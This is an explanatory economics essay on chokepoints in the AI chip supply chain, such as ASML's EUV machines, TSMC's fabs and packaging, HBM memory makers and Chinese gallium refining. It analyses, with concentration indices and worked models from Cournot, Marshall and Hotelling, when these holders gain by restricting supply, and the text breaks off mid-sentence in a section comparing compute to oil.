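# Chokepoint holders in the AI supply chain and their incentives to restrict supply

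## What are the chokepoints, and who holds them?

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has one or a few suppliers and no ready substitute. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several chokepoints. Developers train and run AI models on AI accelerators, processors such as Nvidia's that do this work much faster than ordinary computer chips. Building one takes a printing machine that only one company makes, a factory that very few companies can run, memory from one of three firms, and metals that come mostly from refineries in China. The finished accelerator needs a data centre with enough electricity. A chokepoint holder is the firm or state that decides how much of such an input is sold, at what price and to whom.

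In economic theory, holders have some reasons to sell less than they could and some reasons not to. If they did hold back, the stock of compute (the processing capacity for training and running models) would grow more slowly, and the holders would have a large say in who got it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of them is doing this, because demand for the main parts of AI chips has exceeded supply since 2023, and a seller that is unable to make more looks much the same to a waiting buyer as one that is unwilling to.

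### From mineral to data centre

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the whole AI supply chain, finds that Chinese smelters make about 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal, the raw form of the silicon in chips. Five firms supply about 90 per cent of silicon wafers, the thin discs on which factories build chips. Gallium production is even more concentrated, with China producing about 99 per cent of the world's 909 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025. Gallium goes mainly into power and optical components, not into the accelerator's main processor. Refiners recover it as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains traces of it. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese metal appeared.

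The next step is lithography, in which a chip factory uses light to print circuit patterns onto the wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

Those machines go to the fabs, the factories that turn wafers into working chips. Taiwan's TSMC is by far the largest company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts its share of that business at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, with Samsung next at 5.9 per cent. These shares cover old and new processes together. TSMC has rivals at the leading edge. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both brought out devices on 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, in the first quarter of the year. But TSMC has most of the capacity,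 and its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines were full in the second quarter.

The processor also needs memory beside it that can supply data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory chips. Nvidia's B300 accelerator carries 288 gigabytes of it, about twice the amount in the company's earlier H200. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all HBM. The same three firms make most of the world's conventional DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones.

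Advanced packaging connects the processor to the memory stacks. In CoWoS, TSMC's version, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far more connections between them than conventional packaging. TSMC does roughly 90 per cent of this work, so it holds both this step and the one before it, chip fabrication.

*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports that HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI chips, while leading-edge wafers also go into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. One of the four could therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but could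 get more HBM almost only by outbidding the other three.

The last chokepoint is electricity. Grid operators, utilities and planning authorities share control over it, and none of them controls it in the way that ASML controls EUV. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, some 1.5 per cent of world consumption. That share does not threaten a global shortage, but it is difficult to get enough power to a particular site by a particular date. In the United States a typical new power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the spare capacity, some housing developers were told from 2022 that they might wait until 2037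 for a connection.

The other steps have so few suppliers largely because of cost. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a brief by Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, lists high fixed costs among the forces that shape these markets. Akimitsu adds learning by doing, in which unit costs fall as a producer's cumulative output grows. A newcomer therefore starts with higher costs than the incumbent and can go bankrupt before it catches up.

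### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The calculation is to square each supplier's share of the market, add the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

where each s is a share written as a fraction. The worked example in the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* has four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent of a market. The squares are 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.26, and the index is 2,600. A single seller scores 10,000 and a crowd of tiny ones scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case a little under four.

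US agencies regard a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They lowered the threshold from 2,500 in 2023, and the second Trump administration has kept it at 1,800, Global Legal Post reports. Akimitsu applied the index to the whole AI supply chain, with values as of July 2026. The last column below is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Step | Leading supplier | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index |
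|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Top three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| *US threshold for "highly concentrated"* | | *1,800* | *5.6* |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Cloud computing rental, which gets a good deal of attention from competition authorities, falls below the line, while the physical inputs behind it are far above. Electricity has no row because Akimitsu treats it as a queue rather than a market with shares.

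These numbers depend on the date and on how the market is defined. The HBM figure uses the shares that Lapedus reports in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* for the third quarter of 2025: 57 per cent for SK Hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron. By the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50 per cent and Samsung 33, according to SamMobile (2026). If Micron had the rest, the index was down to about 3,880. For all DRAM, the index was about 2,750 in the same quarter, based on the shares in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, which include 10 per cent for the Chinese maker CXMT. For packaging, a DIGITIMES forecast for 2026 put 28 per cent of world capacity in "CoWoS-like" processes. If all of that belonged to other companies, TSMC's share would be 72 per cent and the index would be about 5,200 instead of 8,100. All of these figures are well over 1,800, so the steps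 are still highly concentrated, but small differences between them mean little.

A more serious limit is that a high index does not prove that anyone is restricting supply, or even could. Akimitsu notes that a firm with a large share may still lack the power to raise prices if new firms can enter easily or if the buyer is itself powerful. Entry into these markets is not easy, but the buyers are few and very rich, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

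The index also does not measure how tight supply is. Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025. It eased during 2025 because TSMC built more capacity, but TSMC remained the dominant packager throughout. HBM became less concentrated between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026, yet in May 2026 all three makers had effectively sold out.

### Shortage and restriction

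In a shortage, the supplier is making all it can and buyers want more. A restriction is a deliberate choice to supply less, either by a holder that could profitably sell more or by a state that forbids the sale. Both lead to high prices and long waits, so these symptoms are not evidence of restriction. Better evidence is how the holder acted, such as whether it left plant idle or turned down a profitable expansion. TSMC's packaging business in 2025 looks like a shortage by that test, since the company was adding capacity while customers queued.

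A new fab takes years to build, so a company running at full capacity today may be short of supply because it chose years ago to build too little. Economists call it capacity discipline when producers choose to add capacity more slowly than demand would justify. Its effects are hard to distinguish from those of honest caution about a boom that might end.

A holder's motives and methods also depend on whether it is a firm or a state. A firm normally restricts supply to make more money, and it can do so by raising its price. A state may want domestic industry or leverage over a rival, may accept a financial loss to get it, and usually acts through licences. In the HBM trade with China, the seller was willing to supply but a government restricted sales. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export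 controls closed off most of that market. The big American chip designers were increasing their HBM orders at the same time, so buyers outside China soon faced a shortage.

The index can mislead because it treats firms and states alike. Akimitsu's score for gallium counts China as one supplier, however many companies run the refineries. That is reasonable only to the extent that the Chinese state acts as a single seller, as it did when it required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Counting countries instead of companies raises Akimitsu's index for developers of leading AI models from around 500 to above 5,000.

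Holding back supply costs a chipmaker more than a metal producer, at least once the fab exists, because a fab can't recover the revenue lost when its machines sit idle. A refiner that sells no gallium this year can sell it next year, perhaps for more. Buyers can also stockpile gallium, which protects them for a while if sales stop. Chips can be stored too, and companies do hold stocks of both finished and half-built ones. Epoch AI notes that at the end of the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia had processors that had been through the fab and were still waiting for packaging and memory. But accelerators lose value quickly as better ones arrive, so companies gain little from hoarding them.

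### Markup, cost share and elasticity

A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a share of the price. Some economists divide by the cost instead, which gives a larger number. Akimitsu cites an estimate by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger that American firms now charge on average 61 per cent more than the cost of the extra unit. At that rate, an extra unit that costs $100 to make sells for $161, a markup of 38 per cent of the price.

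An input's cost share is the fraction of a product's total cost spent on that input. If the share is θ, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 per cent of the component cost of the four designers' AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52 per cent at the start of 2024, while packaging made up 15 per cent and logic 13 per cent. Its widest range for the 63 per cent figure is 54 to 73 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in HBM prices would add about 6 per cent to the cost of the components, while the same rise in packaging prices would add only 1.5 per cent. Gallium's share is close to zero, which is why Akimitsu argues that the danger from minerals is losing the supply, not paying more for it.

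The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. Good estimates for AI inputs are scarce, but Akimitsu cites a US Department of Energy estimate for a related material, heavy rare earths. If their price doubled, makers of certain magnets would use about 43 per cent less of them, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.8. When the elasticity is below one, buyers spend more in total after a price rise. Here they would pay twice the price for 57 per cent of the quantity, so sellers would take in 14 per cent more money.

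## When does a supplier gain by selling less?

When the elasticity of demand is below one, a seller that cuts its sales takes in more money and saves the cost of the units it no longer makes. A seller that is free to set its price would therefore keep raising it until the elasticity was above one, where further cuts in sales reduce its revenue.

To see where it stops, suppose it cuts sales by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of ε, the price of everything it still sells rises by about 1/ε per cent. Against that, it loses the profit on the units it gave up, which is P − C on each, where P is the price and C is the cost of one more unit. The gain and the loss balance when

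(P − C) / P = 1 / ε

The left-hand side is the markup as a share of the price, which is a third when the elasticity is 3 and two thirds when it is 1.5. If American firms follow this rule, their average markup of 38 per cent implies that their customers' elasticity is about 2.6.

### The demand for an input

Demand for high-bandwidth memory is derived from demand for the accelerators that contain it. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) sets out when a supplier of such an input can raise its price a great deal, using the example of a strike by plasterers. Builders cannot easily do without plasterers, and their wages are such a small part of the cost of a house that a 50 per cent rise would hardly affect how many houses people buy. The other two conditions are that buyers badly want the finished product and that the other suppliers, such as bricklayers, will accept less money when there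 is less work.

John Hicks turned most of this into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give the simple version, which assumes that the other inputs are available in any quantity at a constant price:

elasticity of demand for the input = s × e + (1 − s) × t

Here s is the input's cost share, e is the elasticity of demand for the finished product, and t measures how easily producers can switch to other inputs. If t is 1, a 1 per cent rise in the input's relative price makes producers use 1 per cent less of it relative to other inputs. If t is 0, they need the same amount per unit of product whatever its price.

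If an input has no substitutes and makes up 10 per cent of the cost of a product whose elasticity of demand is 1.5, the formula implies that the elasticity of demand for the input is 0.15. Suppose the supplier then cuts its output by 10 per cent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the product sold | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Price of the product | 100 | 107.3 | +7% |
| Cost of the other inputs, per unit | 90 | 90 | 0 |
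| Price of the input, per unit | 10 | 17.3 | +73% |
| Input supplier's revenue | 1,000 | 1,555 | +55% |

When 10 per cent fewer units are on sale, buyers bid the product's price up by about 7 per cent. The other inputs cost the same, so the whole rise goes to the supplier of the scarce input. Buyers spend 3 per cent less in total, and that loss falls on the other suppliers, who sell 10 per cent less at an unchanged price.

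Each further cut adds less profit than the one before. After the first cut, the input accounts for 16 per cent of the product's cost, and the elasticity of demand for it has risen to 0.24. But if the input costs 10 to make and all the assumptions hold, the supplier profits most by cutting supply until the product's price has tripled and its sales have fallen by about 80 per cent. The input would then sell for 21 times its cost. No supplier of AI chip parts charges close to that much, so at least one assumption must fail in practice.

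Substitution can remove the supplier's gain. If t is 1 instead of 0, the elasticity in the example is 1.05, and the same 10 per cent cut lowers the supplier's revenue by half a per cent. The gain also depends on how sensitive buyers are to the product's price, and nobody has a good estimate of that for accelerators. With a product elasticity of 3, the revenue gain is 22 per cent instead of 55.

Whether the supplier gains depends most on who collects the higher price. Marshall described the most a scarce supplier can get as the product's price minus the cost of the other inputs, but someone else may take part of that margin. If an accelerator's designer has fixed the input's price in a contract, the designer keeps the whole 7 per cent price rise and the supplier simply loses a tenth of its sales. In the example, the supplier has to collect about 15 per cent of the price rise to keep its revenue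 from falling.

A small cost share doesn't help a supplier that buyers can replace. *Factor Price Elasticity of Demand* (St John, 2025) retells an example from George Stigler. Irish carpenters account for a tiny part of the cost of building houses, but if they alone ask for more money, builders hire Polish or German carpenters instead. In the formula, a smaller share makes demand less elastic only if e, the elasticity of demand for the final product, is larger than t, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Similarly, accelerator designers can hardly do without HBM, but they can replace one maker's HBM with another's if the other has any to spare.

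### Several holders at once

An accelerator needs a processor, packaging and memory in roughly fixed proportions, and different companies control them. Cournot studied this problem in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), using the example of brass, which is made from copper and zinc. He supposed that one monopolist owned all the copper and another owned all the zinc.

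Suppose demand for the finished product is Q = 1 − P and production costs nothing. A single owner of every input would earn P × (1 − P), which is highest at a price of 0.50, so it would sell 0.50. If three owners instead set their input prices independently, each chooses its price p to maximise p × (1 − P), where P is the sum of the three prices. Each owner's best p equals 1 − P, the quantity sold, so each charges 0.25, the product costs 0.75, and sales fall to 0.25.

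| Independent owners | Price of the product | Quantity sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.188 |

Buyers get half as much as they would from a single monopolist, and the owners are worse off too. An owner that raises its price reduces everyone's sales but considers only its own lost sales. Salinger (2008), in *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot*, notes that the European Commission's 2007 merger guidelines make the same point about complementary goods. Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, generalised the result to a chip maker that needs licences from N patent holders, who together take a markup of N/ε instead of the 1/ε a single holder would take.

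Cournot's owners all sell to the same buyer, but ASML sells to TSMC, which sells to Nvidia. In such a chain, each monopolist adds its markup to a price that already includes the previous one's markup. Akimitsu credits this result, known as double marginalisation, to Spengler in 1950. With the same demand curve, a chain of two monopolists sells a quantity of 0.25 and a chain of three sells 0.125.

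Supply can therefore be well below the level a single monopolist would choose, even if no holder intends it. The effect is weaker when one company owns more than one step, as TSMC does with fabrication and packaging, because that company has a reason to keep the combined price down. Differences in strength between holders also weaken it. *Royalty Stacking and Validity Challenges* (Llobet and Padilla, 2022) shows that owners of strong patents have reason to moderate their royalties, which forces owners of weak patents to cut theirs to avoid a court challenge. That mechanism is specific to patents. In chips, the closest thing to a weak patent is a step where customers already have an alternative in development.

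The result changes again when one input cannot be made in sufficient quantity. Demand then fixes the total price buyers pay for all the inputs together, but nothing in Cournot's model determines how two monopolists split it. In AI chips, the split depends on bargaining and earlier contracts. Cournot also showed that when competing producers make the inputs, relaxing the limit on one lowers its price and raises the price of the other. Memory makers can therefore expect to gain when TSMC adds packaging lines. A holder whose step is not the bottleneck gains nothing from a small cut, because the product's output stays the same until that step becomes the bottleneck.

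### Reasons to sell more

A high price attracts competitors. An incumbent can deter them with limit pricing, which means setting a price just low enough that a newcomer could not recover the cost of its plant. Suppose the incumbent's cost is 100 a unit and a newcomer would need to charge 130 to break even. The incumbent could charge 160 until someone else builds a plant, or a little under 130 indefinitely. If it sells the same amount either way and loses the whole market on entry, then at an interest rate of 10 per cent the lower price is worth more when a rival could be running within about seven years. When entry takes longer, the higher price is worth more. Limit pricing should therefore matter less for EUV machines, where entry is slow, than for most products.

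Newcomers care about the price after they enter, so limit pricing deters them only if they take today's low price as a sign that the incumbent could survive a price war. Spare capacity is often a more convincing sign. Akimitsu argues that nobody will build a gallium refinery to compete with a dominant producer that can cut its price below cost until the newcomer fails.

Customers can also change their products. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt, went from about 10 per cent of the electric-vehicle battery market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025, according to figures that Akimitsu cites. Other substitutions have been much slower. Many people expected manufacturers to switch from copper to aluminium once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years, and they haven't switched. Buyers more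 often use less of a material than stop using it. Cutting supply may therefore be profitable for years before substitution erodes the gain.

The markup rule describes a seller that posts a price to many small customers. Chokepoint holders mostly negotiate with a few very large customers, and a contract can set the quantity as well as the price. In the chain of two monopolists above, separate pricing gives them a combined profit of 0.188. If they agree to supply 0.50 instead, their combined profit rises to 0.25, and they can divide it so that both gain. A large buyer can also threaten to finance a competitor. Such bargaining power tends to lower the price and raise the quantity for the buyers who negotiate, but it may leave less for smaller ones.

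Sellers of long-lasting goods have another problem, which Ronald Coase described in 1972. Once a monopolist has sold machines at a high price to the customers willing to pay the most, it is tempted to lower the price and sell to the rest. Customers expect this, so they wait, and the monopolist has to charge less from the start. In the extreme case its market power disappears. It can avoid this by leasing the machines or by limiting how many it can make. Coase's argument fits lithography machines poorly. They last for many years, but a maker that takes years to expand cannot suddenly sell many more of them, and its customers lose sales while they wait. The argument fits memory and finished wafers even less well, since buyers need new ones for every accelerator they build.

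Repeat business discourages a fab from exploiting a shortage. A chip designer has to commit to a fab's process long before production starts, and moving a finished design to another fab is slow and expensive. Once a manufacturer has designed its product around something, the owner can demand far more for it, a danger Shapiro calls holdup. A fab that raises its prices this way in a shortage will collect more that year, but designers will plan their next products to depend on it less. *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), describes long-term relationships between fabs and customers as a way to manage this mutual dependence. ICLE sees these relationships as evidence of a healthy market, but they are also compatible with high prices, as long as the supplier raises them gradually.

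Competition law is a weaker restraint than people often assume. In the United States, a firm that has won its monopoly lawfully may charge what it likes. European Union law forbids a dominant firm to charge unfair prices or to limit production at consumers' expense, but the authorities seldom bring cases over price alone. Both systems severely punish agreements between rivals to restrict output. Akimitsu argues that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated steps because they are foreign or state-controlled. This is right about Chinese refineries but overstated for ASML, TSMC and the memory makers, which sell into the United States and Europe and must obey competition law there.

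### When there are a few rivals

HBM is different because it has three makers. Rivals that each choose their own output together sell more than a monopolist would but less than many small firms would. In Cournot's model, each firm's markup equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. The average markup, weighted by market share, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index divided by 10,000 and then by the elasticity. An index of 3,880 and an elasticity of 1.5 give an average markup of 26 per cent of the price, even without collusion.

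A large firm can gain by cutting output on its own when its rivals are sold out, because they cannot replace the lost supply. Suppose the short-run elasticity of market demand is 0.3 and a firm with half the market cuts its output by 1 per cent. Market supply falls by 0.5 per cent and the price rises by about 1.7 per cent, so the firm's revenue goes up. If its rivals have idle machines, they fill the gap and the firm earns less.

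Rivals could do better still by jointly selling only as much as a monopolist would. Cournot saw that this was unstable, because each could gain for a while by selling more, and he thought only a formal agreement could sustain it. As Salinger points out, Cournot doesn't seem to have considered that rivals might sustain it without one. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each firm limits its sales because it expects the others to sell more if it doesn't.

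Whether joint restraint lasts depends on how much the firms care about later profits. Take the demand curve Q = 1 − P again, with no costs and two firms. If they share the monopoly output, each earns 0.125 per period. A firm that produces more to maximize its own profit earns 0.141 for one period, but after its rival responds, both earn 0.111 per period. Restraint is more profitable if a firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 53 cents or more today. The threshold is 57 cents with three firms and 75 cents with ten.

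Those thresholds are easy to meet if a period is three months, but harder if rivals need years to notice and respond. Tacit collusion therefore lasts best where prices are visible, products are alike, orders are small and frequent, and firms keep spare capacity to retaliate with. HBM's few sellers and high barriers to entry help sustain collusion. But its buyers place huge orders on private terms, and a single contract can be large enough to make undercutting the other sellers worthwhile. When every production line is full, no firm can raise output to cheat or to retaliate. The firms then reveal their intentions mainly through the plants they decide to build.

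### Restriction or caution?

A leading-edge fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to ICLE, and its owner commits the money years before it knows what demand will be. If demand disappears, the owner is left with a fab that has few other uses. TSMC has spent roughly 30 to 50 per cent of its revenue on plant and equipment since 2009.

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion to build. If the AI boom lasts, which has a 60 per cent chance, the fab's earnings will be worth $32 billion in today's money. If the boom ends, they will be worth $8 billion. The average is $22.4 billion, so building now brings an expected gain of $2.4 billion. But the company could instead wait a year and build only if the boom has lasted. It would lose $3 billion of earnings by missing the first year, leaving a gain of $9 billion if the boom lasts and nothing if it ends. That averages $5.4 billion, or about $4.9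 billion after a year's interest at 10 per cent. The company therefore does better by waiting, even though building now would be profitable on average and customers are queuing.

That calculation does not involve keeping prices up. A company that already sells a lot has this additional reason to wait, because new capacity lowers the price of everything it makes. If 10 per cent more output lowers the price by 5 per cent, the company loses 5 per cent of the revenue from its existing sales. A newcomer has no existing sales, so it would not face that loss. In principle, an incumbent is therefore restricting supply if it won't build a plant that a newcomer with the same costs and forecast would build. This test is hard to apply because outsiders don't know the incumbent's forecast and a newcomer would rarely have the same costs.

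Competition also makes delays harder to interpret. Even a monopolist acting only out of caution will build later than a cautious firm with competitors, because it has less reason to fear losing customers to a rival. ICLE argues that high margins in this industry are rewards for scarce skills and successful innovation, and cites ASML's margins as an example that owes nothing to restricting output. High margins can arise that way, but restricting output would produce them too.

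The best evidence of why a supplier won't expand comes from cases where someone else offers to take the risk of a slump. If customers will pay for a production line in advance, or sign contracts to buy its output, a slump would cost the supplier much less. If the supplier still refuses to expand, its refusal needs another explanation, such as a lack of engineers or tools, or a wish to keep supply short.

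### What to check in each case

A company is likely to gain by selling less when most of these conditions hold:

- Buyers can't replace the input for several years, and will pay more for the finished product rather than go without.
- The company's own step limits how much of the product gets made.
- The company collects the higher price itself, instead of losing it to the chip designer or the holder of another step.
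- Its rivals are full, or expect to lose from expanding.
- A newcomer would need many years to start production, even with a large customer's money.
- The extra profit outweighs what the company would lose when customers design their next products to need less from it.

The list applies only to companies, since a state may restrict supply when none of these conditions holds.

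## Are chips scarce in the way that oil is?

A seller may also hold back today to sell more later. The owner of an oil field can do this by leaving the oil in the ground. If chokepoint holders could do the same, they would have a reason to restrict supply whenever they expected an AI boom, even if there were too many sellers for any of them to influence the price.

### Selling now or later

The economist Harold Hotelling worked out the oil owner's choice in 1931. *From Depreciation to Exhaustible Resources* (Missemer, Gaspard and Ferreira da Cunha, 2022) traces his analysis to the theory of depreciation. He was responding to conservationists who claimed that private owners would use up finite resources too fast.

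Whether an owner sells oil now or later depends on the scarcity rent, which is what a seller earns above cost because the input is limited. For oil, it is the price minus the cost of extracting one more barrel. Suppose the rent is $50 a barrel today and the interest rate is 10 per cent. An owner who sells a barrel now and banks the $50 will have $55 in a year. If owners expect next year's rent to be more than $55, they leave oil in the ground, which raises today's price and lowers next year's. If they expect less than $55, they sell now and today's price falls. Prices adjust until the expected rent next year is 10 per cent higher than today's. Under Hotelling's rule, the scarcity rent on any finite, storable resource rises at the rate of interest.

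The price rises more slowly than the rent if extraction costs anything. When a barrel sells for $50 and costs $40 to extract, the rent is $10. If the rent has to rise by 10 per cent, to $11, the price goes up by only 2 per cent.

The rule fixes how fast the rent grows, and the size of the stock fixes its level. Suppose many small owners have 100 units to sell over two periods. Extraction is free, interest is 10 per cent, and the price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold, q. The rule then requires

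1.1 × (100 − q₁) = 100 − q₂, where q₁ + q₂ = 100

The owners sell 52.4 now and 47.6 later. If everyone expects the most any buyer would pay in the second period to double from 100 to 200, the right-hand side becomes 200 − q₂, and the owners sell only 4.8 now. Today's price doubles from 47.6 to 95.2, even though today's demand hasn't changed.

### A single owner, or one large one

Stiglitz asked in 1976 whether an oil monopoly would leave its customers much worse off than competing producers would. A monopolist compares marginal revenue in two periods, which is the price of one more unit minus the revenue lost by lowering the price on all the others.

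| | Sold now | Sold later | Price now | Price later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many owners, steady demand | 52.4 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
| One owner, steady demand | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Many owners, boom expected | 4.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 104.8 |
| One owner, boom expected | 26.2 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 126.2 |

With steady demand, the monopolist postpones the sale of 2.4 units and earns about 0.2 per cent more than the small owners would in total. Stiglitz (1976) explains why the gain is so small in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*. A monopolist of an ordinary product profits by selling less in total, but the owner of a fixed stock eventually sells all of it and can only change the timing. If extraction is free and the elasticity of demand is constant, the monopolist charges the same prices as competitive owners would.

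When a boom is expected, the monopolist sells more now than the small owners would, to avoid flooding the market during the boom. The price then rises by 71 per cent between the periods, far more than the interest rate. Stiglitz points out that speculators would buy the resource now and store it, and if storage were free they would push prices back to the competitive path.

A monopolist holds back more supply than competing producers would if extraction is costly or if buyers will find substitutes later. In the second case, it profits by charging a high price while buyers have no alternative.

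Tullock, in *Monopoly and the rate of extraction of exhaustible resources*, a reply to Stiglitz, objected that elasticity is never constant in reality and that owners may never sell what they hold back. The second point holds in the example if the stock is 150 instead of 100. Small owners would sell all of it, at prices of about 24 and 26 in the two periods. A monopolist would still sell 50 in each period, at a price of 50, and never extract the last 50. Stiglitz's result therefore holds only if the resource is scarce enough that a monopolist would want to sell all of it.

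Most of the world's oil has come from a large cartel, OPEC, and many smaller producers. Salant's *Exhaustible resources and industrial structure* (1976) analysed a market like this. The cartel cuts its sales, and the outsiders sell at the higher price without cutting theirs, so they take a disproportionate share of the extra profit. But they also run out sooner, which eventually leaves the cartel as the only supplier. A chip maker that held back supply could not outlast its rivals in this way, because they have no fixed stock to use up.

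### What prices have done

Prices have seldom followed the Hotelling rule. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule* (Livernois, 2009) reviews several decades of work on eleven metals and fuels, including copper, nickel, coal and petroleum. In price records from 1870 to 1990, no price clearly rose over the whole period, and most were falling at the end. Many rose steeply after 2001, much too fast for the rule to explain.

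Market prices test Hotelling's rule only indirectly, because the rule is about scarcity rent, which economists usually have to estimate by subtracting an estimated cost from the price. A 1981 study of Canadian nickel, described by Livernois, put the rent at no more than 5 per cent of the metal's value, at a time when known reserves were about 70 times annual production. If such a rent grew by 3 per cent a year, it would add only 0.15 per cent a year to the price, and a small improvement in mining would hide that. Later work on the same industry found a wide gap between price and cost, but attributed most of it to the market power of the dominant producer, INCO. Hart and Spiro (2011) also question whether scarcity rent is a large part of oil and coal prices, according to their abstract, which Giberson reproduces in *Hotelling Takedown*.

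Technology is one reason prices haven't risen. Owners use up the best deposits first, which raises costs, while better methods lower them. Lin and Wagner (2007) built a model in which the two effects can cancel out, and found that the model held for 8 of the 14 minerals they studied.

Discoveries also affect how scarce oil is. Livernois cites a 1987 US Geological Survey estimate that there was at most a 5 per cent chance that as much as 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be found and developed. Over the next two decades the world pumped 478 billion barrels and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. *Optimal Exploration of an Exhaustible Resource with Stochastic Discoveries* (2022) shows that when exploration is costly and its results uncertain, prices can rise more slowly than the interest rate even though owners plan as Hotelling assumed.

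The evidence that best fits the rule comes from timber. In the Pacific Northwest, logging firms bid at auction for the right to cut forests several hundred years old, so researchers can observe something close to the rent directly. The rise in bids implied a believable interest rate of 8.6 per cent, but the bids were so volatile that the test would probably not have rejected the rule even if it were false.

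Livernois notes that scarcity rent is hard to separate from profits due to market power or a temporary lack of capacity. Chips are not drawn from a depletable stock as oil is, so whatever a chip maker earns above the cost of making one more chip must come from market power or tight capacity. Some of those earnings pay for the fab.

### Which AI inputs can wait?

*Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions about timing, notes that a unit left in the ground in Hotelling's problem neither grows nor perishes. If a unit loses value over time, its owner needs a bigger price rise to make waiting worthwhile.

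Idle time in a fab, a packaging line or a memory plant is lost for good, so no price rise can make waiting worthwhile.

Finished accelerators lose only part of their value in storage. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites Nvidia figures that each generation, released roughly every two years, runs trained models about five times as fast as the last. Suppose newer generations reduce an accelerator's value by 30 per cent a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Storing one for a year would then be profitable only if a shortage raised the price of all accelerators by more than 57 per cent.

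Refiners can stockpile gallium, but there is no finite deposit for its owners to ration. Akimitsu notes that gallium has no reported reserves because it is everywhere in small amounts, and that the scarcity arises at the refinery. If a refiner doesn't recover the gallium from this year's bauxite, that gallium won't be in the ground next year, because the ore has already been processed for its aluminium. Supply is limited by how much gallium refineries can recover each year, so a gallium refinery is more like a fab than an oil field.

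Natural gas, which fuels many of the power plants that supply data centres, is much more like oil. An owner can leave it in the ground for a year and still have it. The same is true of copper and other ores that are mined for their own sake rather than as by-products. But Akimitsu finds that, for every mineral with reported reserves, concentration is lowest in the ground and highest at the refinery. Ownership of the ore, which can be kept for later, is therefore spread more widely than control of refining capacity, which is lost when it goes unused.

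Land is in fixed supply, but use doesn't deplete it. An owner who leaves a data-centre site empty for a year loses a year's rent, and so has less reason to wait than the owner of a gas field. The main exception is an owner who expects a much better tenant later and would have to sign a long lease to rent the site now.

### Stocks and flows

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that compute is like oil because it is valuable, concentrated, controllable and scarce. The first three claims are well supported. Compute matters economically and militarily, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and governments already restrict exports of chips and the tools that make them. Production of the most advanced AI chips is also more concentrated than oil production is today, which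 makes compute easier to control.

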